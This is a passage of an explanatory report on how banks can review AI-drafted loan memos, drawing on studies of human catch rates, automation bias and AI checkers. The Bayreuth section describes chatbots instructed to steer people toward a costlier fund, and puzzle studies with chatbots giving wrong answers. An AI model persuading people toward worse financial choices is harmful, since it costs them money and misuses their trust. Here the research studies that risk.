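For the loan memo, suppose κ is 20 minutes, R is 10 minutes, and an escaped error creates 600 minutes (ten hours) of work. Suppose also that q is 40%, close to the share of memos with a contradiction in Luo and colleagues' study. At the start of the review, each minute has about a 2% chance of finding an error (0.4 ÷ 20). Finding one saves 590 minutes, so that minute of checking saves almost 12 minutes on average. The threshold q† is 20 ÷ 590, or 3.4%, and the best checking time is 20 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.034), or about 49 minutes.

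After those 49 minutes, 3.4% of memos would still contain an error. When checking is worthwhile at all, this escape rate always equals q†, because further checking is not worthwhile beyond that point. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | κ | c | q | Best checking time | Memos with an error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan memo | 20 min | 600 min | 40% | 49 min | 3.4% |
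| Escaped errors cost ten times as much | 20 min | 6,000 min | 40% | 96 min | 0.3% |
| The AI system makes fewer errors | 20 min | 600 min | 10% | 22 min | 3.4% |
| The AI system makes very few errors | 20 min | 600 min | 2% | 0 min | 2% |
| Errors are easier to find | 10 min | 600 min | 40% | 32 min | 1.7% |

A bank may not know c to within a factor of ten, but a rough guess is enough because checking time grows with the logarithm of c. Each tenfold increase in c adds about 46 minutes of checking. Setting c at ten hours is probably too low for a $20 million loan, since a bad decision could cost the bank part of the loan.

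Cutting the share of faulty drafts from 40% to 10% saves 27 minutes but leaves the escape rate unchanged, because the reviewer checks less when drafts are better. Making errors easier to find saves time and halves the escape rate, which gives the bank another reason to require pinpoint citations.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the draft contains at most one error that matters, the reviewer fixes a checking time in advance and uses all of it, repairs never introduce new errors, and there are no false alarms. The reviewer is also assumed to know the true error rate and care about the whole cost of an escaped error. The first assumption often fails because errors tend to cluster in the same memos. A credit reviewer may also work through a fixed list of claims instead of searching at random, in which case another hour would add little once the list was finished.

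Lijo collected no data on people and tested parts of the model only on AI reviewers. The values of κ, R and c in the loan example are invented, so a bank should not adopt 49 minutes as a rule. The model is more useful for explaining why an expensive decision needs a longer review and why reviewing less can look like a success.

### Why trusting the AI too much looks efficient

If the reviewer believes that only 4% of memos are faulty when 40% are, the same formula gives a checking time of three minutes, and about 34% of memos reach the committee with an error.

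This reviewer looks excellent when judged by review time alone. Checking and repairs take an average of 4 minutes per memo, compared with 53 for a reviewer who knows the true error rate. But the extra errors that escape review add an average of 183 minutes per memo later. After subtracting the 49 minutes saved, the bank loses 134 minutes on each memo. If the lending team records review times and another department handles loans that go wrong, nobody may notice the connection between the faster reviews and the later work.

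When the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to overestimate it, because too much suspicion does far less harm than too little. A reviewer who assumed that every memo was faulty would check each one for 68 minutes, and the bank would lose only about 6 minutes per memo compared with the ideal.

The exact losses depend on the search formula, which describes how the chance of finding an error grows with time. But Lijo proves that, whatever the formula, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate checks for no longer than one who knows it, and lets through at least as many errors.

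### Reviewers with little reason to check

A reviewer may know the true error rate and still check too little. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. The worker weighs what they personally gain from success and lose from failure against the effort. The employer also wants the task done correctly, but has a larger or smaller stake than the worker.

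In the illustrative settings Huang and colleagues chose, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A check may therefore be worthwhile for the employer but not for the worker, even if the worker is neither lazy nor subject to automation bias.

Lijo's formula suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose the bank loses 6,000 minutes to an escaped error, but the reviewer bears only 600 of those minutes, in extra work and embarrassment. The reviewer would check for 49 minutes instead of 96, and ten times as many errors would escape. If the reviewer's share were only 60 minutes, q† would be 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, the same as the share of faulty memos, so the reviewer's best choice would be to sign without checking.

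Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in checking ability can decide whether someone does a whole task by hand or hands it all to the AI system and checks the result. In their model, the worker does best by giving the system either all of a task or none of it. People who are good at checking become more valuable to the employer, while some weaker checkers become less valuable than they were without AI. A more accurate AI system can make this worse, because some workers respond by handing over more and checking less.

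This theoretical result is about workers who use AI for their own tasks, so it applies most directly to standard-tier documents, where the analyst may act as reviewer. An independent credit reviewer faces a different choice but may have the same gap between personal and company costs.

The bank can narrow that gap by counting review hours as part of the reviewer's job, recording useful corrections in performance reviews, and having someone repeat a few reviews without warning. Bonuses need more care because, in Huang and colleagues' model, changing workers' incentives does not steadily improve results for the employer. A bonus for each error found could also lead reviewers to report misplaced commas without reading the covenant.

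### One reviewer or two

How much a second signature helps safeguard a large loan depends on how the two reviewers work. Suppose, for illustration, that one reviewer working alone would catch 70% of the errors in a memo.

| Arrangement | Errors left | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | Nobody covers the reviewer's blind spots |
| Two in sequence, both careful | 30% × 30% = 9% | The second person may trust the first person's signature |
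| Two in sequence, and the second catches only 20% of what remains | 30% × 80% = 24% | The second review adds little but looks reassuring |
| Two in sequence, and the first also relaxes and catches only 50% | 50% × 80% = 40% | Two signatures give worse protection than one |
| Two working independently, with unrelated blind spots | 30% × 30% = 9% | The bank pays for two full reviews and time to compare them |

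Two people reviewing in sequence can therefore do worse than one if each expects the other to find the errors. Working separately reduces the temptation to rely on each other, particularly if each must write down their findings before seeing the other's. But both will still approve the 3.1 figure if neither knows that covenants define earnings in their own way, so a credit officer and a lawyer would make a better pair than two credit officers.

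Lijo's model also suggests that a second person helps mainly by bringing different knowledge. In the model, the chance of missing an error depends only on the total time spent searching, so two identical reviewers who spend 25 minutes each do no better than one who spends 50. In practice, a second person may also be less tired or more willing to question the analyst.

Independent reviews also help estimate how many errors remain. If one reviewer finds six errors, the other finds five, and three are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3, or 10. Between them, they have found eight, so about two may be left. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it will be too low if some errors are hard for both reviewers to spot.

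For most full-tier documents, one qualified reviewer with enough time is a sensible minimum. Sequential review works well when the second reviewer needs the first reviewer's result. For example, a lawyer confirms the covenant's definition of earnings, and a credit officer then recalculates the ratio. For the largest loans, the bank can pay for two independent reviews. If the reviewers still disagree after comparing findings, the committee should see both opinions, because a single agreed signature would hide the disagreement.

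## How well reviewers find errors in AI drafts

In the experiment closest to a finance team's work, managers caught an average of 41% of errors. At that rate, two independent reviewers would leave about 35% of a memo's errors (0.59 × 0.59). They would leave only 9% if each caught 70%, but the 70% was an assumption.

Very little of the evidence comes from financial professionals checking AI drafts. Much of it comes from comparable tasks, such as teachers correcting grades or savers choosing a fund, so a bank needs some care in applying it to a credit committee.

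### How many errors managers caught

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budget documents, and human resources (HR) managers reviewed job descriptions. Of the 1,261 managers who answered an initial survey, 857 returned for this task. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

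The main measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines two others. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are errors. Recall, or the catch rate, is the share of the errors that the reviewer flags. Suppose a budget contains ten errors and a manager flags six passages, of which four are errors:

- precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%
- the catch rate is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%
- F1 is 2 × (0.67 × 0.40) ÷ (0.67 + 0.40), or 0.50

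F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays fairly close to the lower of precision and recall, so a manager can't score well by flagging every line or only one obvious mistake.

Managers reviewing what they believed to be an AI tool's work found 41% of the errors. On average, about 30% of the passages they flagged contained no error. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.48.

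The real catch rate may have been even lower. These scores cover only the 713 managers who submitted a review and leave out the 100 who submitted nothing. The researchers also scored managers only on the documents they reviewed, so errors in documents they never reached apparently did not count as missed.

Managers were not very good at judging when they needed help, either. Wiles and colleagues asked them whether they wanted somebody else to review the documents too. When asking carried no penalty, about 98% of the tool group said yes. The researchers then turned the request into a bet, in which managers who asked would gain three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lose three if they had caught more than half. Only about 45% asked. Since the average catch rate was below half, many of those who declined would probably have won. In the tool group, 58% made the choice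 that suited their own performance, which is not much better than chance.

A bank should therefore be wary of letting reviewers decide when a memo needs a second opinion. Loan size is a more reliable trigger.

A low catch rate matters less when errors cluster, as they did in Luo and colleagues' investment memos. Suppose a memo contains three errors and a reviewer has an independent 41% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all three is 0.41³, or about 7%, but the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.59³, or 79%. A reviewer who rechecks the whole memo after finding any error would therefore recheck it most of the time. The $20 million loan memo contains only one error, so its reviewer would have no other error to prompt a recheck.

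### Errors that show only when documents are compared

The mistake in the loan memo is also hard to find, because a reviewer can see it only by comparing the presentation with the loan agreement.

A small study from October 2026 suggests how much harder such comparisons are, although it tested whether people could spot altered documents, not errors in AI-drafted memos. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar documents. They used AI agents to replace the holder's name, address and identification numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants, producing 134 altered files. The amounts, dates and balances stayed the same. The researchers then hired three people with experience as underwriters or loan processors and gave each of them one applicant's files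 without mentioning the alterations.

The three made 132 judgements. They gave a reason that matched a real alteration in only 14 (10.6%) and passed the file as clear in 115.

| Where account or identification numbers disagreed | Judgements | Reviewer noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Within one file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| Nowhere | 31 | 0 |

The reviewers sometimes said a statement looked wrong, but none of these comments pointed to an actual edit. One complaint was about inconsistent backgrounds, which the genuine statements had too.

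The study had only three reviewers, too few to establish a catch rate for the profession. Every file had been altered, so the study can't show how often the reviewers would have suspected a genuine one. One reviewer also corrected a mislabelled results sheet after submitting it, which changed 18 judgements from suspicious to clear. Still, the difference between 39% and 6% is large, and it is consistent with how people read a stack of files, one at a time. A bank can respond by specifying which pairs of documents reviewers must open side by side. For any loan with a covenant, one pair should be the agreement and the source of the earnings figure.

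### Whether the supposed author matters

If reviewers miss errors because they trust AI too much, they should do better when they think a person wrote the draft. Wiles and colleagues tested this by giving managers the same documents, with the same errors, and changing only the description of the author. One group read that they had prepared the documents themselves with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who had reported to them for six months. A third read the same about Alex, a human employee.

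On average, the label made no detectable difference. The catch rate was 0.3 percentage points lower under both the "AI employee" and "human employee" labels than under the "AI tool" label. The margin of error was about 4 points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. About a quarter of the tool group later failed to identify the author correctly, so some managers may not have taken in the label.

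The managers overlooked most of the mistakes even when they thought a colleague had made them, so automation bias does not explain every missed error. A bank that worries about its review of AI drafts may find that its review of human drafts has also been weak.

The results were different among managers whose firms list AI agents on organisation charts. In the initial survey, 23% of managers worked at such a firm.

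| Measure | All managers, tool label | Change with "AI employee" label | Managers with AI agents on the chart, tool label | Change with "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Precision | 70% | −2.6 points | 70% | −7.7 points |
| Catch rate | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for another review when tickets were at risk | 46% | +2.2 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
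| Responsibility that managers gave themselves | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility that managers gave the AI system | 14% | +3.1 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

In this subgroup, F1 fell by about 16% from its starting score, and requests for another review rose by 44%. Wiles and colleagues think that managers who see AI as a member of staff feel less responsible for its work. One manager they interviewed said of an AI system's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

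The extra requests for review may have been reasonable, since managers who caught fewer errors had more reason to ask for help. Their choices suited their own performance about 17 points more often than under the tool label. The danger, as with any two reviews in sequence, is that the second reviewer relies on the first.

There are reasons to treat the subgroup result as a lead rather than a settled finding. If the 23% share held among the managers analysed, the subgroup had about 190 people, or about 60 per label. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the characteristics that the researchers used to balance the groups: whether people work in finance or HR, how often they review others' work, and how often they use AI. Organisation charts are not among them, and the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the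 researchers planned this comparison in advance. In the paper's favour, Wiles and colleagues looked for the same pattern among daily AI users, technology firms and large firms, and did not find it.

### Why press reports say 18%

Many people will have read a simpler, more alarming account of this experiment. O'Donnell (2026) wrote in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that managers who reviewed an AI employee's document found fewer errors. Neither mentioned that the effect appeared only in a subgroup, or that the average effect was zero.

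The omission probably began closer to the source. Three of the paper's four authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and some of them also wrote an article about the study for *Harvard Business Review*. BCG's short summary of that article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), gives the 18% as a result from "more than 1,200 managers". It also gives shifts in responsibility of 9 and 8 percentage points, which are the subgroup's figures in the March draft, so the 18% is almost certainly a subgroup figure too.

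The 18% figure probably differs from the draft's 16% because it measures something else. The 16% is the fall in F1, although the draft's abstract calls it a fall in "error catching". The subgroup's catch rate fell by 7.1 points from 37%, a relative fall of about 19%, and a slightly different calculation could easily give 18%.

Some accounts were more careful. Krass explained in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that differences among the groups were generally too small to be statistically significant. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July 2026 version of the paper, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. The 16% figure was unchanged, and the label still made hardly any difference for most managers.

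The episode shows why a support check has to cover scope. An analyst who cited any of the shorter accounts for "managers catch 18% fewer errors" would have a real source with the right number, but the claim would still be wrong for most managers.

### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

Whether a grade was attributed to a colleague or an AI system did matter in an experiment with teachers, but only for one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The teachers could use the list to work out the fair grade, which was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI system, then asked each teacher what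 grade the work deserved.

A teacher who left the grade of 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair grade. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points away if it was labelled as an AI system's. That is a difference of 0.2 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues report a larger difference of 22%, based on a regression that estimated it at 0.3 points. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

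Teachers who thought the AI system was capable were more likely to let its harsh grade stand. Younger, highly educated teachers who felt confident with technology deferred to it most. A bank might choose similar people to review AI drafts, but it shouldn't assume that being comfortable with AI makes someone a better checker.

The label's effect was small compared with the errors that remained under both labels. Even when every answer was already marked and the harsh grade came from a colleague, teachers' grades were still almost half as far from the fair grade as the original 5. The starting grade seems to have influenced teachers regardless of who supplied it.

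If credit reviewers react as these teachers did, they may be slower to correct an AI memo that makes a sound borrower look weak than one that makes a weak borrower look sound. This is speculation, since a grade and a credit assessment differ in many ways. But the error in an unfairly negative memo would be hard to discover later, because a bank eventually learns about the bad loans it made, but not about the good borrowers who went elsewhere after it turned them away.

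### Persuasive answers that are wrong

Unlike a numerical grade, a credit memo gives reasons for its recommendation. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg of the University of Bayreuth tested how far an AI system's arguments can sway people who are choosing an investment. Participants in an online experiment decided how much to pay regularly into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees.

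Each person had chosen an amount to invest, and one provider was always better for that amount. In a hypothetical example, provider A charges $1 per purchase and takes 10% of the final value, while provider B charges $5 and takes 4%.

- On payments of $100, A leaves 99 × 0.90, or $89.10, and B leaves 95 × 0.96, or $91.20.
- On payments of $40, A leaves 39 × 0.90, or $35.10, and B leaves 35 × 0.96, or $33.60.

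These amounts then grow or shrink with the index in the same proportion. Someone paying in $100 at a time should therefore choose B whatever they expect the market to do.

Some participants could discuss the choice with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to promote one provider, chosen at random. Compared with people who had no advice, the share choosing well was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive in another version, in which Greubel and colleagues presented it as the bank's own and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice.

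Human advisers who stood to earn a commission also swayed people toward better or worse choices, but less than the bank's chatbot did. Compared with these advisers, who had no professional training, the chatbot raised good choices by a further 9.9 points when it promoted the better provider and cut them by a further 13.6 points when it promoted the worse one. Professional financial advisers had more influence than the untrained ones, but still less than the chatbot. The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments, such as pointing to fees, and gave clear recommendations about equally often.

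Nobody normally instructs a credit-drafting tool to mislead the bank, but an analyst who wants the loan approved could ask for "the strongest case for lending" and might well get it. The fund choice also depended on a calculation that, much like the covenant ratio, takes less than a minute with the right formula, yet many participants evidently relied on the conversation instead.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for a related habit, adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

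Shaw and Nave let participants consult a chatbot that was secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot's answer was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after wrong answers. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment and feedback for each puzzle. These changes affected overall accuracy, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered it.

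Both experiments also show why a bank wouldn't want to ban AI drafts outright. In the Bayreuth experiment, good advice helped people nearly as much as bad advice hurt them, and in the puzzle experiment it helped more than bad advice hurt. The benefit depends on how often the system is right and whether anyone notices its errors.

### What carries over to a credit committee

None of these experiments tested a real committee reviewing a real AI-drafted memo. Some of the differences from that setting raise the catch rate, and others lower it.

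| Experiment | Participants' experience | What they stood to gain or lose | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Managers who review such documents at least quarterly | Tickets, on the decision to ask for another review | Five documents in 20 minutes |
| Ren and colleagues | Former or current loan processors and underwriters | A fixed fee of $25 or $30 | 42 to 47 files, advertised as one to three hours' work |
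| Goulas and colleagues | Working teachers | A €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey | One exercise with the answers already marked |
| Greubel and colleagues | Online participants acting as savers | Payment linked to the investment | One choice between two funds |

The best reason to expect a credit reviewer to find more errors than the managers did is that the reviewer has more time. Someone who spends 49 minutes on one memo, with the accounts and the loan agreement open, should find more than a manager with four minutes for each budget. But a committee member who reads six memos the evening before a meeting may have no more time for each than the managers did, and probably doesn't have the source documents at hand.

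Higher stakes should also help. A credit officer who signs off a bad loan may have to explain it for years, while the worst outcome for a participant was a smaller payment. But it is uncertain how much they help, because reviewers rarely bear the full consequences of an error and the payments in Shaw and Nave's third experiment did not solve the problem.

General experience evidently doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. The managers were experienced, about 60% of them had graduate degrees, and they regularly reviewed the kind of document they were given. The teachers were grading, which is part of their job. Specific knowledge may help more, though the experiments did not test this. A reviewer who knows that covenants have their own definitions of earnings, for example, will look for the definition.

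The catch rate could also be lower than 41% in everyday work. The managers knew they were looking for errors, and all five documents contained some. A credit reviewer who reads several sound memos in a row may stop expecting mistakes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that firms may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check AI systems as the systems become more reliable. Better drafting tools would then make fewer errors, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of them.

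Having several committee members read the memo is probably less of an advantage than it seems, because they all read the same text, usually without the sources, and are likely to miss the same things.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends making people responsible for overseeing AI only if they have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment had expertise but very little time, and missed most of the errors. A bank that hasn't tested its reviewers has no good reason to assume they would find more than half of them.

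### What helps reviewers find more errors

The most useful evidence comes from a task that resembles checking a memo's figures against a company's accounts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly taken from it. Each participant checked ten figures, accepting each one or flagging it as wrong.

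The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. Some participants saw three correct figures at the start, while others saw three wrong ones. Some had to enter the right figure whenever they flagged an error, while others only had to flag it. And some could earn a bonus for good performance. A week earlier, some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI.

Having to enter the right figure made people accept more of the AI system's errors. Entering a correction took little work, but accepting the AI's figure took none. Many review procedures create the same incentive, since a credit reviewer who questions a number may have to find the correct one, rewrite the paragraph and explain the delay. A better procedure would let the reviewer flag a claim with one click and a few words, and make the analyst responsible for fixing it.

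The bonus had no consistent effect. Together with Shaw and Nave's results, this suggests that a bank can't improve checking just by paying reviewers small rewards. Larger stakes, such as a reviewer's promotion prospects, might have a different effect.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic. Sceptics caught more errors than people who favoured automation, and they were also more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting everything. Researchers can't assign people to be sceptical, so some other trait may explain part of the difference. Still, the finding agrees with the experiment on teachers, in which those most confident with technology deferred most. For a full-tier memo, a bank could reasonably prefer a qualified reviewer who doubts the drafting tool to an equally qualified one who championed it.

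Warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which people took on less of an AI system's bias if they had first learned that it could make mistakes. The participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. The disclosure in the Bayreuth study did not help, but it was about the bank's financial interest, not the risk that the advice was wrong. A warning on a credit memo is therefore more likely to be useful if it specifies the mistakes the system tends to make, such as confusing adjusted and reported earnings. Reviewers will probably stop noticing a general disclaimer that appears on every page.

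Firms can also stop calling AI systems employees. This costs nothing and, if the subgroup result holds up, would help most at firms that have already put AI agents on their org charts. Wiles and colleagues recommend making a person answerable for each agent's work, setting minimum standards for important reviews, and using extra reviews to supplement careful checking rather than replace it. These suggestions are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

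Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources somewhat improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. Asking reviewers to write down their own view before reading the draft may also reduce the influence of its numbers on their judgment.

It may be better to have software, rather than people, look for mismatches between documents. Ren and colleagues suggest testing automatic consistency checks and independent verification of the sources alongside human review. Software can compare every account number in a 45-file loan application within seconds, whereas the three loan professionals noticed only 6% of the mismatches between files. Comparing identification numbers requires only exact matching, but software would have to interpret the text to detect that two documents use "earnings" in different senses.

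## Using a second AI model as a checker

A bank can have a second AI model check each draft before the reviewer sees it, since a language model can compare what the presentation and the loan agreement mean by "earnings". In two recent tests on research papers, the best systems found about 70% of the errors that researchers had planted. That is well above the 41% that managers caught in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, although the tasks were very different.

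### How the check works

For the loan memo, the check could run as follows:

1. The analyst gives the checking model the memo, the saved sources and every other document the decision requires. If the checker gets only the folder the drafting system used, it won't have the loan agreement either.
2. The instructions name the comparisons to make, such as each covenant ratio against the clause that defines it.
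3. For each claim, the checker returns the claim, the evidence and a verdict.
4. Ordinary software confirms that every passage the checker quotes really appears in the source.
5. The analyst corrects the errors. The reviewer receives the new version with a list of all the flags, including those the analyst dismissed and why.

Part of the checker's output might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
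|---|---|---|
| Earnings are $20 million | The management presentation gives $20 million as adjusted earnings | Supported only as adjusted earnings |
| Net debt is within the covenant limit | The loan agreement uses reported earnings, which the accounts put at $16 million | Contradicted, because 62 ÷ 16 = 3.9 |
| No customer provides more than 10% of revenue | Search of the notes to the accounts for "customer" and "concentration" found nothing | Not confirmed |

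The third verdict matters because a checker that can answer only "right" or "wrong" has to guess when the documents don't settle the question.

Specific instructions help a checking model find more errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older models review conference papers containing 145 seeded errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check figures and claims. Half of the reviews written without access to the papers' figures described those figures anyway, which is why step 4 is worth doing.

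How the model reads a long document also affects how many errors it catches. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in research papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of them when it read each paper in one pass, and 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, a system that works through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. In a loan agreement, such a summary could keep the definition of earnings from the first pages available when the model reaches a covenant that uses it many pages later.

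### Errors in financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* tested models on financial documents with the FinED-Bench benchmark. The main set has 973 Chinese documents, including research reports, tender announcements and insurance contracts, with 4,123 inserted errors. Financial experts supplied examples of common mistakes, and GPT-4o wrote similar ones into the documents. GPT-4o then checked whether each error suited its context, and five experts removed the bad ones. To score, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error correctly.

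GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.48. It caught 67% of the errors, but only 38% of its flags were correct. For comparison, two second-year finance students checked 100 of the documents.

| Kind of error | Example | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by students | GPT-4o's flags that were correct | Students' flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A date of 30 February | 79% | 61% | 39% | 83% |
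| Financial knowledge | "Price-to-book" instead of "price-to-earnings" | 52% | 45% | 43% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | Growth of 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in the table | 57% | 44% | 28% | 85% |

The students missed more errors of every kind, but they were usually right when they flagged something. This is a reason to let the model search widely and have a person decide which flagged errors are real.

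GPT-4o caught about 90% of impossible dates and wrong units, but only 27% of incorrect legal references, 22% of calculation errors and none of the ambiguous wording. A bank should use ordinary software for calculations. Models also did much worse on long documents. The best F1 score by any model was 0.60 on short industry research reports and below 0.10 on long bond prospectuses.

GPT-4o helped to create and filter the errors, which may have favoured it in the results. The researchers ran the main tests in May 2025, and today's leading models probably do better. The newer GPT-5 scored 0.53 and caught half of the errors on a small set of 56 English documents. The models saw only the document, not its sources, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well they would catch an internally consistent memo that misreads the covenant.

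### False alarms

A checker that flags every claim will catch every error, so a checker's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) measured both rates for 14 models. The models checked the financial statements of large US companies, 43 sets without errors and 62 with one altered figure. Nine models flagged at least 95% of the error-free sets as wrong, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which flagged all of them.

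The models' arithmetic was often right. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the statement gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The remaining $16.8 billion was in other current assets that the simplified statement didn't list. Panda's instructions included a checklist of totals that may have encouraged this mistake, so different wording could produce fewer false alarms.

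Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms, but some of the altered figures had telltale decimals. When Panda rounded them like the rest of the statement, the model's catch rate fell to 79%. A simple program that tested 15 fixed accounting relationships caught 52% of the errors, also with no false alarms.

A checker can save time even if most of its flags are false alarms. With GPT-4o's accuracy on FinED-Bench, about three in every eight flags would be real errors. If each flag takes two minutes to check, a person would find those three errors in 16 minutes, compared with 100 minutes to check the whole loan memo. But people who have dismissed twenty false alarms may dismiss the next flag without reading it. When Nguyen and colleagues opened OpenAIReview to the public, users liked more comments than they disliked, and most of their complaints were about false alarms and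 trivial points. Before using a checker, a bank should test it on memos known to be correct as well as on memos with deliberately inserted errors.

### Errors that every system missed

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he made it harder by deleting important text as well as inserting mistakes. He then ran the papers through nine versions of general-purpose models and two commercial review tools.

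The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the 11 systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

A credit memo that leaves out an important customer's departure has the same kind of fault. Litvak's systems had only the altered papers, so a checker that also has the borrower's accounts and the bank's list of questions for every credit memo may do better.

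Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, but many of the other comments may have been valid criticisms of the original research. An AI model judged which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions by hand.

Low cost is the best argument for AI checking. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper, so a bank could have it check every claim in every full-tier memo, including the ones a tired reviewer would skip. AI can also examine the working files behind a document. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), several scientists credited AI reviewers with finding problems in a study's computer code that the human reviewers had missed. A bank could have AI check the spreadsheet behind a memo in the same way.

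### One checker or several

Checkers tend to miss the same errors, so a second one may help less than Litvak's pooled result suggests. The table compares the pooled results with what the systems would have found together if their misses had been unrelated.

| Test | Best single system | All systems together, if misses were unrelated | All systems together, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, 11 systems | 71% | Over 99.9% | 93% |
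| Nguyen and colleagues, 6 models | 71.6% | 99.3% | 83.3% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers. If each misses a share m of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (the Greek letter rho), the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that both checkers miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses 30%, the results are:

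| Correlation | Errors both miss | Extra errors the second checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 21.0% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 16.8% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% |

Choosing a checker from another developer should reduce the correlation between the two models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or built on the same base model, make more similar mistakes. It found the same of more accurate models, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

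Using models from different developers may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one reading method, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, that share was slightly higher across families.

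A checker's accuracy can matter more than low correlation. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the share of errors that both checkers miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Replacing one checker with a model that misses 20% of errors would cut it to 12.6%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. A bank should therefore choose an accurate checker first and, between two similarly accurate ones, prefer the one from a different developer than the drafting model.

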